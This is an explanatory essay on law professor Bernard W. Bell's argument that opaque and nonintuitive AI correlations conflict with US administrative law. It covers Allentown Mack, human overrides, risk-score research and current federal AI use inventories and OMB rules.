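# Bernard W. Bell on AI in Government Agencies and Administrative Law

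## Who is Bernard W. Bell, and what rules bind a US agency's decisions?

Bernard W. Bell is a law professor at Rutgers University in New Jersey. His main field is administrative law, which governs how US government agencies make decisions such as who gets disability benefits, what a car may emit, and which firm to fine. According to his Rutgers Law School faculty profile, *Bernard Bell*, he clerked for Judge Amalya Kearse of the federal appeals court in New York and for Justice Byron White of the Supreme Court, then practiced at the firm Sullivan & Cromwell. He then joined the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, first as an assistant US attorney in the civil division and later as senior litigation counsel, and came to Rutgers in 1994. The profile is partly out of date, since it lists a report due in fall 2011 as forthcoming.

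Bell writes only a little about AI. Most of his work concerns the separation of powers, how courts should read statutes, and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. Of fifteen recent posts he wrote for *Notice & Comment*, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, three are about AI policy, all in one series on federal efforts to override state AI laws.

His main work on how agencies themselves use AI is one article, Bell (2021), *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* He argues that AI could make low-level officials' decisions more consistent and agency rules more precise. But its workings are opaque and its correlations often make no intuitive sense. These traits conflict with legal requirements that agencies judge people individually by announced criteria, connect their rules to a purpose and open their decisions to outside review. Bell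 concludes that this conflict will hold back the most ambitious uses of AI, at least for now.

The article appeared in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The issue, Tushnet, Strauss and colleagues' *The Administrative State in the Twenty-First Century* (2021), was about whether to dismantle, adjust or rebuild the system of federal agencies. Mark Tushnet, the guest editor, put Bell's essay under rebuilding, next to one by the law professor Cary Coglianese, and suggested that automated regulation might soon offer "something like a proof of concept." The placement is odd, because Bell spends most of his essay on obstacles. The Academy's summary, *Deconstruct?* (2021), contrasts the two essays and presents Coglianese as the more hopeful.

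### What agencies do, and what they have to prove

Bell's objection is legal, so it depends on what the law already requires of agencies. Many of those requirements come from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Before the Act, as Tushnet recounts in the issue's introduction, each new agency came with its own body of law, and courts reviewed agencies under a jumble of standards. Reformers wanted one set of rules whatever the subject matter. Those common rules are why Bell can argue about AI in government generally, rather than agency by agency.

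Bell divides coercive agency work into the usual categories of enforcement, adjudication and rulemaking. Enforcement means monitoring regulated firms and people, finding violations and seeking penalties. Agencies have a lot of freedom in enforcement because they cannot monitor everyone or pursue every violation. The law also treats the choice of whom to investigate as mostly harmless, because a firm that has complied will face no sanction and the burden of being investigated generally does not count as an injury. So an algorithm that only picks whom to investigate is used in the area where the law constrains agencies least.

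Adjudication means deciding one person's or firm's rights, claims or obligations, such as a veteran's benefits, an immigrant's status, a license or a civil fine. Some of these decisions look like trials, while others are closer to looking up an answer in a table, because an agency with an enormous caseload cannot hold a full moral inquiry into each one. The Social Security Administration decides disability claims in five fixed steps. At the last step, it decides whether the economy has enough jobs that the claimant could still do, using a grid that gives a yes or no based on the claimant's age, education and physical capacity. Bell argues that the question of who deserves public support, which could have been left to each adjudicator's conscience, has already become routine without any AI.

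Rulemaking produces general commands that resemble statutes. Some of these, called legislative rules, have the force of law. Before issuing one, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, take public comments (sometimes thousands), and address the issues they raise. Guidance rules direct the agency's own staff or tell the public what the agency thinks, but they lack the force of law.

Bell illustrates the difference with an example about gas pumps. A federal statute lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stop unfair and deceptive trade practices. Suppose the FTC concludes, perhaps after extensive consumer research, that a gas station deceives customers if it does not post octane ratings on its pumps.

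- If the FTC puts this in a guidance rule, the statute remains the only binding law. Each time the agency goes to court against a station, it has to prove that this station's failure to post the ratings was deceptive. The owner can answer that no customer was confused.
- If the FTC puts it in a legislative rule, it need only show that the ratings were not on the pump. Whether anyone was deceived no longer matters, and the owner has lost that defense.

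To issue a regulation, the agency must first go through the comment process, but the regulation then helps it in every later case. The gas station is much better off under guidance in theory, but the difference is smaller in practice. Tushnet's introduction notes that a business facing an expensive defense has strong reasons to follow guidance anyway, and that it will find guidance harder to challenge in court than a regulation. The distinction matters for AI because an agency could put an algorithm's findings into either form, and the form would determine what the agency has to show.

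Courts review agency decisions, usually with some deference. In a formal adjudication, which the agency decides on the record of a hearing, the court applies the substantial evidence test. It upholds the agency's conclusion if a reasonable person could have reached it from that record, even if the judge disagrees. Bell observes that in close cases an agency can often support either outcome. An agency could therefore grant benefits to one claimant and refuse them to another with a nearly identical file, and a court applying this test would let the refusal stand.

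Courts review less formal adjudications and regulations under the arbitrary-and-capricious test. They set aside agency action that lacks a reasoned basis, for example because the agency ignored a relevant factor, relied on an irrelevant one, or never connected the evidence to its choice. Because the test concerns the agency's reasons, a judge can uphold a policy they dislike or set aside a sensible one that the agency failed to explain.

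Neither test determines what a statute means. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, courts decide that for themselves and give an agency's reading weight only to the extent that its reasoning is persuasive. Bell examined this change in a 2025 law review article. The 2021 essay predates the decision, but its argument is mostly about explanation, which agencies must still provide.

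### Opaque is one thing, nonintuitive is another

Bell writes about what he calls AI/ML algorithms, short for artificial intelligence and machine learning. In ordinary government software, a person writes the rule, such as paying a benefit if income is below a certain figure. An AI/ML program instead searches past data for features that tend to go together, then uses the pattern to predict or classify new cases. In supervised learning, the past cases carry labels, such as whether a claim succeeded or failed, and the program learns to predict the label. In unsupervised learning, the program looks for clusters or unusual cases in unlabeled data. Bell concedes in a note that people still choose the data and tune the model.

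He thinks such programs are good at grouping cases, spotting outliers, finding which features occur together, and predicting. He thinks they are much weaker at estimating the effects of an intervention and cannot settle ethical questions. This describes the prediction tools of about 2020 and has limited bearing on chatbots that draft text, which agencies now use widely.

Bell has two separate worries about these programs, opacity and nonintuitive correlations, which he sometimes combines under the phrase "black box." Opacity means that outsiders, and often the program's own makers, cannot say how it got from the inputs to the result. A nonintuitive correlation is a statistical link that predicts well although nobody can see why the two things should be connected. Bell takes the distinction from Selbst and Barocas (2018). *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* calls the first problem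 "inscrutability" and traces it to complexity. A model's rules can be so numerous and interdependent that no person can work through them.

The standard example of the second problem is an algorithm that predicts which style of shoe a person will like from the fruit that person usually buys for breakfast. Bell took it from Selbst and Barocas, who were quoting the law professor Paul Ohm. Suppose the entire model is the rule that people who buy grapefruit prefer loafers. The model is transparent, since anyone can read it, apply it and check it against sales data. But it is still baffling, because no one would guess that shoppers think about breakfast when they choose shoes.

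Suppose a bank uses a model to predict loan defaults from four hundred facts about an applicant's finances. Each fact is plainly relevant, but they interact in thousands of ways, so nobody can trace how the model reached its answer for a particular applicant. This model is opaque but not especially nonintuitive, though many real models are both.

The main contribution of Selbst and Barocas is their argument that the two problems need different remedies. A usable description of the rules would address opacity, but it would not help in the grapefruit example, where the description is already complete but the reason for the rule is missing. They also distinguish both problems from secrecy. An agency that hides a simple formula can fix that by publishing it, but publishing the code of a very complex model may not help readers understand it. Either problem causes trouble for an agency that must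 give reasons, and Bell's legal objections draw on both.

### What agencies were using, and what they report now

Bell took most of his examples from *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure and recommends improvements. The researchers looked for AI at 142 federal agencies, leaving out small ones and the military and intelligence services. They relied mostly on web searches between January and August 2019. They found 157 uses at 64 agencies, but only 53 of the uses were fully deployed. Their computer scientists rated just 12% of the uses as clearly sophisticated. That figure is low partly because the public documentation for 61% of the uses had too little detail to judge.

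These tools are now history, but they are the kind Bell had in mind. At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a system called ARTEMIS looked for people who repeatedly traded on inside information. Software first read the forms that companies file to announce important events between their regular reports. A machine-learning program then picked out events or market changes that seemed worth reviewing. An official reviewed that output and decided whether to continue. If the official went ahead, SEC staff asked brokers for the relevant trading records. An unsupervised model then compared these with records from earlier requests, searching for anomalies that might point to insider trading.

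Social Security used algorithms to help process disability claims, but judges still decided them. The agency tried grouping similar claims so that the same administrative law judge (an agency official who hears cases) could take them together. It also estimated each claim's chance of success from a few attributes and moved those likely to succeed to the front of the line. Another program, Insight, checked draft decisions for errors such as citations to nonexistent regulations or misuse of the jobs grid. Managers could also use it to find common mistakes, judges whose decisions were out of line with the rest, and policies that needed clarifying.

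In all of these, a person made the decision that mattered, and Bell says the same of most of the uses in the ACUS study. His article is therefore largely about letting AI make such decisions, which agencies had not yet done.

The federal government now keeps its own inventory of AI uses. The 2025 inventory, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) last updated on April 14, 2026, lists 3,611 uses submitted by 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. GovExec reports a 105% rise from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% rise. The 69% figure matches a higher 2024 total of 2,133, which appears in CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026).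 Brookings' breakdown of the 2024 inventory also fits that total, so 69% is probably the better number.

Even that overstates the change. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, but *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* cites a spokeswoman who told FedScoop that the agency was reporting more fully, with no major change in actual use. About 9% of the listed uses have been retired, and Brookings found that nearly 60% of those with a stated stage of development were still in pilot or earlier. The 157 uses of 2019 can't serve as a baseline either, because outside researchers found those by searching, while agencies report the current ones themselves. AI use has clearly grown a lot, but these counts can't show exactly how much.

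The more relevant figure for Bell's purposes is the 445 uses that agencies classed as "high-impact," a label that requires the AI's output to be a principal basis for a decision or action. Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that this definition is "extremely narrow." A tool like the one that reordered Social Security's queue could well fall outside it, because a judge still made the award. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the information on risk controls that OMB requires.

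Agencies also seem to rely more on contractors to build their tools than they did before. In the 2019 survey, agencies had built 53% of the tools in-house, a finding Bell cited to temper his worry that contractors' trade secrets would keep algorithms from the public. Among the 2025 uses with information about who built them, Brookings found that contractors were involved in about 63%, and in 72% of those fully deployed. Most entries lacked this information, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests more of the secrecy that Bell hoped in-house work would limit.

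In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department said cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human reviewer in the AI loop, according to Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*.

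## Which agency decisions does Bell think AI could improve?

Bell starts from a management problem. An agency's leaders set policy, but the line officials, the lower-level employees who decide individual cases, do not all apply it the same way. Leaders can train their staff, write rules or add internal review, but review duplicates work, and the agency then has to keep the reviewers consistent with one another. Some officials also resist their leaders' policies. Bell repeats a remark attributed to President Truman that General Eisenhower would give orders in the White House and nothing would happen.

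Written rules help officials follow policy and help superiors notice when they don't. Bell illustrates the drawbacks of rules with a 1960 Federal Aviation Administration rule that barred anyone who had reached 60 from flying for an airline, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. The rule was easy to apply, since an inspector needed only a birth date. But many pilots over 60 had a much lower risk than many pilots under 60, so the rule grounded safe pilots and let some riskier ones keep flying. A doctor who read each pilot's medical records would have judged the risk better, though different doctors would have drawn the line in different places.

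Bell thinks discretion is most useful when a case depends on something that a rule's drafters did not foresee or could not quantify. It is less clear whether officials use it that way. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes an older study of British bail decisions in which a simple decision tree using a handful of cues accurately reproduced the judges' decisions. If that is typical, discretion may fit decisions to individual cases less than its defenders hope.

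The Social Security disability grid is more precise than a single age cutoff, but it still ignores other differences between claimants who match on age, education and physical capacity. It also becomes outdated. The agency was still using the 1978 grid when Bell wrote, and he notes that regulations are notoriously slow to change.

Bell then considers a rule that could take almost innumerable factors into account. Suppose a model estimated each pilot's heart attack risk from age, blood pressure, test results and a few hundred other facts, and the agency grounded everyone above a fixed level of risk. Pilots with the same records would get the same answer in every office, and a healthy 62-year-old could keep flying. The agency would have the consistency of a rule with fewer of its mistakes. It could also retrain the model as new data came in, although Bell expects judges to dislike rules that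 change without public comment. He adds that the argument assumes circumstances do not change fundamentally.

The best-studied guide to how much AI could refine such decisions is criminal justice, where courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review that research in *Man and Machine*. A common measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. One review of six pretrial tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Most of these tools are simple scoring formulas, and the evidence that machine learning beats them is mixed, possibly because courts record only a few facts about each person. A more sophisticated algorithm applied to the grid's existing inputs would therefore probably gain little, and most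 of the improvement Bell hopes for would have to come from new inputs, such as detailed medical records.

### Predictions, past events and moral judgments

Bell thinks AI/ML is strongest at prediction, and many agency decisions are predictions even if nobody calls them that, such as whether a pilot will endanger passengers or whether a claimant could find work. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, draws a similar boundary in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He thinks machines could plausibly decide high-volume matters with plenty of historical data, such as welfare, hiring and bail, but not many of the questions that now go to trial.

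Other decisions depend on what happened in the past. For example, a company commits an unfair labor practice if it fires an employee for organizing a union. Suppose the key evidence is a conversation that the employee and her manager remember differently. A model might show that companies of this kind often break the law, but that would not establish what this manager said. Bell gives the example of a computer screensaver that is blue 90% of the time. That percentage is a good basis for predicting the screen's color tomorrow. But if someone was looking at the screen at 9:33 last night, it would be odd to ignore the witness and rely on the percentage to decide whether it was blue then.

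The example is a little oversimplified, because the percentage is still evidence after the witness appears. Suppose the witness says the screen was not blue, and is right about such things 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 evenings, the screen is some other color on 100, and the witness correctly reports this on 80 of them. It is blue on the other 900, and the witness wrongly reports another color on 180. So when the witness says "not blue," the screen was blue in 180 cases out of 260, or 69%. If the witness is right 95% of the time, there is a 68% chance that the screen was not blue.

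Bell's narrower point still holds despite the arithmetic. You can't identify an exception from the general rule alone, only from evidence about that particular evening. An employer accused of breaking the law on a particular day may rest its entire defense on being an exception.

Bell's claims about what AI can do have held up less well. In 2021 he doubted that algorithms could help much to resolve conflicting accounts, partly because it was unclear what data they would use. Current language models can read both accounts, compare them with emails and time sheets, point out contradictions and draft findings. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) reports that Nevada planned to use such a tool for contested unemployment claims. It would read hearing transcripts and documents and recommend a ruling for a human referee to sign or revise, to cut the work from three hours to five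 minutes. In a lie-detection experiment, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), the better of two models was right 90% of the time. The experimenters could check its answers because they knew who had lied, which an agency usually doesn't know.

The evidential objection does not apply if a model reaches its finding from the testimony and documents in the case, since that is the evidence Bell wanted someone to use. It still applies if the model calls a statement a lie because the wording resembles past lies. However accurate that method is on average, it relies on the same kind of evidence as the screensaver percentage. The same model could do some of each, and a fluent written explanation might not reveal which. Bell's line therefore seems better drawn by the kind of evidence a system uses than by whether the question concerns the past.

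Bell would also keep moral judgments from algorithms. A lawsuit over a car accident depends on who acted reasonably, which is partly a judgment about who deserves to pay. Bell thinks people would be wary of letting an algorithm decide this, even though it might predict the verdict quite well. Better models don't change this much, since the objection is about who should make the choice. But insurers with huge caseloads settle the moral question in advance by using traffic laws as a rough guide to fault, much as Social Security does with its grid. AI can then help with the remaining work.

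### Should the algorithm's answer bind the official?

An agency with a good algorithm has to decide whether officials must follow it. If they must, Bell expects the agency to need far fewer line officials and the remaining ones to lose status. The agency will also depend on data specialists, who choose the training data, adjust the model and keep it current. Bell suspects that leaders without technical training "may merely have traded one management problem for another," because these choices shape policy and the specialists may be harder to manage than the officials they replaced.

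Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether an unemployment agency could treat an algorithm that binds its adjudicators as guidance, or would have to issue it as a legislative rule after public comment. If the algorithm counted as guidance, the agency could change it easily and without publishing anything. Haim thinks it is still unclear what would make an algorithm binding, and on whom.

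If officials may depart from the algorithm, the agency has to say when, or it will bring back the unequal treatment it adopted the algorithm to remove. Even with limits, officials need to know what the algorithm has already taken into account. Suppose a claimant's file mentions severe insomnia, and the algorithm is so opaque that the official can't tell whether it considered this. Overriding the algorithm on that ground counts the insomnia twice if the algorithm already gave it proper weight, but deferring is a mistake if the algorithm ignored it.

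Even a formal power to override AI advice may have little effect. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers, who officially have the final say. One research participant pointed out that a caseworker who disagrees with the tool may be short of time and has to write a justification, which quality-control staff then check. This requirement is close to the structured override that Bell recommends, and it could easily make nonbinding advice binding in practice.

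### Do human overrides help?

Bell says there is reason to believe that human overrides produce no better results than the algorithm alone, citing Huq. Huq argues that a policy should be judged by all the errors it causes and prevents, and that a human reviewer will catch some of the machine's mistakes but also overturn some correct decisions. He was responding to the idea that people have a right to a human decision, which European data protection law partly recognizes. The case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, shows why that idea is appealing. An automated background check wrongly flagged her, and she lost housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into it.

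Huq's main example is criminal sentencing. The federal sentencing guidelines work like a very simple algorithm, and in 2005 the Supreme Court made them advisory. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. This supports Bell's fear of inconsistency, but it is weaker evidence about accuracy, since there is no agreed correct sentence to compare against. Huq has better evidence on accuracy from two studies of probation officers, whose overrides made predictions of reoffending worse. He also doubts that allowing appeals only by people who lose would fix this. Those who appeal may be wealthier or better informed, and a reviewer has no easy way to tell honest new information from false. He would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the European right to a human decision has failed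 on both accuracy and dignity, and wants other legal protections for human agency.

Later evidence mostly supports Huq. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. But the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, perhaps because they noticed useful information that the algorithm lacked. A blanket ban on overrides would therefore prevent some good decisions, although an agency would have to track each official's results to identify whose overrides help.

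People also misjudge when to defer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. In the lie-detection experiment, people who saw the 90%-accurate model's predictions were right only 76% of the time, because they rejected too much good advice. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* also cites a meta-analysis suggesting that people and AI do better together mainly on tasks where people already outperformed AI.

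Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, partly because judges override them so often. The effect can be larger in close cases, where Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40%. The likely reason is that the recommendation helps protect the judge from blame if the release goes badly.

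Most of this research comes from courts, where someone can later check whether a released defendant was arrested again. It is much harder to check whether a claimant who was refused benefits could have found a job, so I expect the findings to apply only roughly to benefits agencies.

### Dooling's objection and the federal rules

Courts have nevertheless treated human discretion as a safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes how the top courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price call it a trap to answer worries about an algorithm's weaknesses by simply adding a person.

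Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State, has a different concern from Huq, who worries that people spoil good predictions. In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, she worries that agencies use a token person to excuse handing value judgments to AI. She mainly criticizes the use of AI in rulemaking, citing a plan by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, to eliminate half of all federal regulations with 7% of the usual human work. Lawyers would have spent 30 minutes on each proposed and final rule. Dooling argues that officials who owe the public reasons must write those reasons themselves, because people often discover that an argument fails by writing it out, and editing a machine's draft makes it too easy to accept the draft's framing. Her view is compatible with Huq's if Bell's distinction between predictions and moral choices holds.

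Current federal rules do not state that a person must approve every AI decision, so they appear to leave room for Bell's binding algorithm. The rules are set out in OMB's memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) explains that this memo shares its origins with the Biden-era memo it replaced. For high-impact uses, agencies must provide "suitable" human oversight and train the people who operate the system. They must also offer timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate." An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements after a written risk assessment, but must report the waiver to OMB and recertify it every year.

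The Department of Homeland Security's AI policy now lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, even prohibitions, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but critics told FedScoop that this condition would restrain very little.

Human review can also exempt a system from the rules for high-impact AI. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for deciding benefits claims or federal hiring, and says a use can qualify with or without human oversight. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI output generally is not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. On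 that view, a tool that summarizes and assesses job applicants usually does not need the testing and monitoring that the rules require. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that such a tool could still strongly influence who gets hired.

The personnel office's test is hard for an official to meet, because nobody can evaluate the logic of an unexplainable model and a real review takes time. Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who called human review "untenable," was speaking about IT and network tools. He would let AI agents run there without a person only under tight limits, which Will reports include minimal privileges and continuous monitoring.

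## Why does Bell expect courts to reject decisions based on unexplained correlations?

Bell thinks an agency that relies on an unexplained correlation is likely to lose in court, whether it uses the correlation to decide individual cases or writes it into a regulation. For individual cases, he relies mainly on *Allentown Mack* (1998), a U.S. Supreme Court decision in a labor dispute that did not involve computers.

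### The rule announced and the rule applied

In 1990 Mack Trucks sold its branch in Allentown, Pennsylvania, to a company formed by several of the branch's managers. The new company hired 32 of the old employees, and their union asked it to negotiate. The company refused, saying it doubted that most of the workers still wanted the union, and held a poll that the union lost 19 to 13. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that hears such disputes, allowed employers to hold a poll only if they already had a "good-faith reasonable doubt" that the union had majority support. The Board found that the company had no such doubt and ordered it to bargain.

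The Court thought no reasonable person could have reached that finding. The Board accepted that seven of the 32 workers did not support the union, so the union needed 17 of the other 25 for a majority. The Board disregarded a mechanic's statement to a manager that the whole night shift was against the union, and a union shop steward's prediction that the union would lose a vote.

The company alleged that the Board routinely cited "reasonable doubt" but in practice demanded a head count showing that most workers had renounced the union. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that even a perfectly consistent practice of this kind would not save the Board's decision. The Court found it "hard to imagine a more violent breach" of reasoned decision-making than applying a standard different from the announced one. Such a practice leaves the agency's own judges unsure what to do in the next case. Courts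 also have trouble telling whether the evidence was sufficient, because the agency is "disguising its policymaking as factfinding."

Bell applies this to algorithms in three steps:

1. An agency that decides cases must apply the standard it has announced.
2. An AI/ML algorithm builds its own standard from correlations in past data, and this differs from the announced one.
3. The algorithm then applies its own standard consistently, without anyone stating what it is.

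If all three are right, an agency that lets the algorithm decide is doing what the Court forbade, even if the algorithm is consistent.

Bell slightly overstates the precedent. He writes that the Board required proof of lost majority support, but the Court said it did not need to decide whether that was true. The Court also split 5–4 on this part, according to FindLaw's copy of the opinion. Justice Breyer's dissent argued that "objective reasonable doubt" was a technical phrase and that agencies have broad leeway to interpret their own rules. On that view, an agency might say that its algorithm shows what its standard means in practice. The majority, however, refused to look for new rules hidden in an agency's factual findings.

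The second step is the most doubtful, because a standard is what someone has to prove, and a correlation may only be a way of proving it. If the legal question is whether a claimant could find work, a model that estimates this from medical records may be applying the announced standard to unfamiliar evidence. Whether it does depends a lot on what the model learned to predict.

Suppose the Labor Board had trained a model on its decisions from before 1998. If the company was right about the pattern, the model would have learned that employers win only with a head count, and it would have applied that hidden rule more consistently than any human judge. Bell fears this outcome. A model trained on how workers later voted in secret ballots would come much closer to answering the question the Board claimed to be asking. But the first kind of model is easier to build, because agencies have plenty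 of past decisions and often no record of what the right answer was.

The agency would also have to convince a court that it had built the second kind. Under *Allentown Mack*, the Board must draw every inference that the evidence fairly demands, so a model that gave the shop steward's statement no weight would break the rule. If the model is opaque, the agency may be unable to show that the statement affected the result. The analogy therefore better supports an argument about what an agency can prove than a claim that every algorithm applies the wrong standard.

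Bell has a further objection to relying on correlations in cases about past events, which he compares to lawsuits over toxic chemicals. Population studies may show that a chemical causes a disease, but the court has to decide whether it caused this plaintiff's disease. Similarly, a general correlation doesn't by itself show what happened in an individual case.

*Allentown Mack* also gives agencies a way to avoid applying a rule different from the one they announce. The Court said the Board could openly adopt a presumption that might be factually wrong, such as its rule that a newly certified union has majority support for a year. An agency could therefore publish the algorithm's standard as its own. But courts would still review that rule for reasonableness, which is the subject of Bell's second argument.

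### Licensing truck drivers by credit score

Bell imagines an algorithm that finds a correlation between accidents among long-haul truck drivers and the drivers' credit scores, certain genetic markers and a family history of alcohol abuse. The agency turns this correlation into a grid and uses it to grant or revoke licenses. Although any driver can look up the result, Bell expects a court to strike the rule down as arbitrary unless the agency can show an intuitive or causal connection between these factors and accidents. He notes that courts claim to require some rational basis even for statutes, and that they require more of agencies. He also doubts that an agency could avoid the problem by putting such a correlation into guidance for its adjudicators.

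His first objection is that another factor may explain the correlation. Perhaps the worst-paid routes run overnight, so the drivers on them have poor credit because of the low pay and crash more because they are tired. In that case the agency should regulate schedules. Barring people with poor credit would put other tired drivers on the same routes.

Relying on even a fairly strong correlation would exclude many harmless people. To use invented numbers, suppose the grid flags 10,000 of 100,000 drivers, and 4% of the flagged drivers would have an accident over some period, compared with 2% of the rest.

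| | Drivers | Would have an accident | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 400 | 9,600 |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 1,800 | 88,200 |

The flagged drivers are twice as likely as the others to have an accident, but 9,600 of them would have had none. The agency would exclude 24 such drivers for every one who would have had an accident. It would also miss 1,800 of the 2,200 drivers who would have accidents, because they are in the unflagged group. If trucking firms replaced the excluded drivers with people of ordinary risk, 200 of the replacements would have accidents, so the number of drivers who have accidents would fall by only 200, or about 9%.

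These numbers alone don't justify rejecting the rule. The age-60 limit for pilots probably had a worse ratio, since very few pilots of any age have a heart attack in the cockpit. Bell doesn't claim that limit was unlawful. With the age limit, though, everyone could understand why age mattered and argue about whether 60 was the right cutoff.

Bell also thinks the government should generally reward or punish people for their conduct, not their traits. Nobody chooses their genes or their family history. People can change their credit scores, but then drivers who want a license will work on their credit instead of their driving, which would probably make the score a worse predictor.

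Taken literally, the conduct principle is too broad, because it would rule out the pilots' age limit and the use of age in the disability grid. People seem to accept the use of traits when they understand the connection, so the argument again depends on explanation. By that test, Bell's three factors are not equally bad. It is easy to see why a family history of alcohol abuse might matter to road safety, even if it seems unfair to hold it against a sober driver.

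Agencies can also supply an intuitive connection more easily than Bell suggests. An agency could say that people who are careful with money are careful on the road. This sounds plausible but could be false, and a court that accepted it would learn nothing about why the grid works. Evidence of causation would be a much better safeguard, but Bell would apparently accept either.

Bell's last objection concerns public comment. If the agency may say that its method was sound and leave the correlation unexplained, critics must either show that the correlation is a coincidence or find its real cause. Showing a coincidence is easier than Bell implies, because a drivers' association could test the grid on new accident data without ruling out every possible explanation. But the association would need the data, and the grid might pass the test. The association would then have little to say about whether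 a fairer rule could prevent the same accidents.

### The dispute with Coglianese and Lehr

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr are more optimistic. In a summary of their article *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue that sensible use of machine learning could make government more accurate, more efficient and less biased, although officials should keep ways to engage empathically with the public. Bell agrees with them, and cites them, on the point that rulemaking involves value judgments and questions of cause and effect, which limits what these algorithms can contribute.

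Bell says in a note that he disagrees with Coglianese and Lehr about whether an agency must offer an intuitive or causal connection. *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2018) argues that algorithmic government can meet legal demands for transparency, and it emphasizes explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. Under that approach, the agency in the trucking example would not have to say why credit scores matter, but it might explain that it wanted to predict accidents, describe its data and report how well the grid performed on drivers whose records were not used to build it.

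In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, published alongside Bell's essay, Coglianese (2021) goes further and suggests that responsible use of machine learning might serve expert decision-making and democratic accountability better than the status quo does. Much of the disagreement comes from what each compares algorithms with. Coglianese compares them with existing agencies, where two claimants with nearly identical files can get opposite answers. Bell mostly compares them with what the law demands, a standard that human officials often fail to meet too.

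Bell's prediction about courts seems too confident. The arbitrary-and-capricious test requires an agency to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation. If a rule is meant to prevent accidents, good evidence that the grid predicts accidents is at least part of an explanation, and some judges might find it sufficient. They would be less likely to if the agency could have used driving records instead, or if the rule took away people's livelihoods, as this one would.

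Bell has the better argument about race. He says an agency may not use race or gender without a strong justification, and that the probability that an individual resembles the group doesn't count as one. By his account, Coglianese and Lehr think a sufficiently fine-tuned algorithm that considers many factors could overcome this problem. Bell replies that life expectancy tables that use race would be unconstitutional however many other variables the agency added. If two applicants match on two hundred facts and differ only in race, a model that uses race can still produce different results for them, and the facts they share don't justify the difference.

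### Reviewing the process, and the missing due process argument

Huq, and separately Lehr and Paul Ohm, have suggested that courts review how an agency built and tested its algorithm instead of judging each result. Bell finds this appealing but asks how judges without technical training could do it. Courts faced a similar problem when Congress gave agencies more power over complex scientific subjects. They responded with "hard-look" review, checking whether the agency had considered the relevant factors, ignored irrelevant ones and let the public participate. Bell quotes Judge David Bazelon, who argued in a 1976 nuclear power case that judges who can't weigh technical evidence should concentrate on procedure.

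That precedent is weaker than it looks because the Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1978. In *Vermont Yankee*, it held that courts generally may not impose procedures on agencies beyond those the law requires. A judge can still ask whether an agency tested its model and answered serious criticism, but usually can't order an outside audit just because it seems wise. Hard-look review also doesn't settle the trucking case, because the judge would have to decide the disputed question of whether a credit score is a relevant factor.

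Bell's article makes no argument from the Due Process Clause, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure when the government takes away someone's life, liberty or property. This is a significant omission for an article about benefits and licenses. The usual due process test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case in which the Supreme Court let Social Security stop a man's disability payments without first holding a full hearing. Under that test, courts weigh how much the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the government's interests, including cost.

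An algorithm that lowers the risk of mistakes at low cost does fairly well on this test. But accuracy on average doesn't help a claimant whose file contains someone else's medical records. That person needs to know which facts the agency used and have a chance to correct them, and both safeguards are fairly cheap. The test therefore supports a right to see and dispute the inputs more strongly than a right to a full explanation of the computation.

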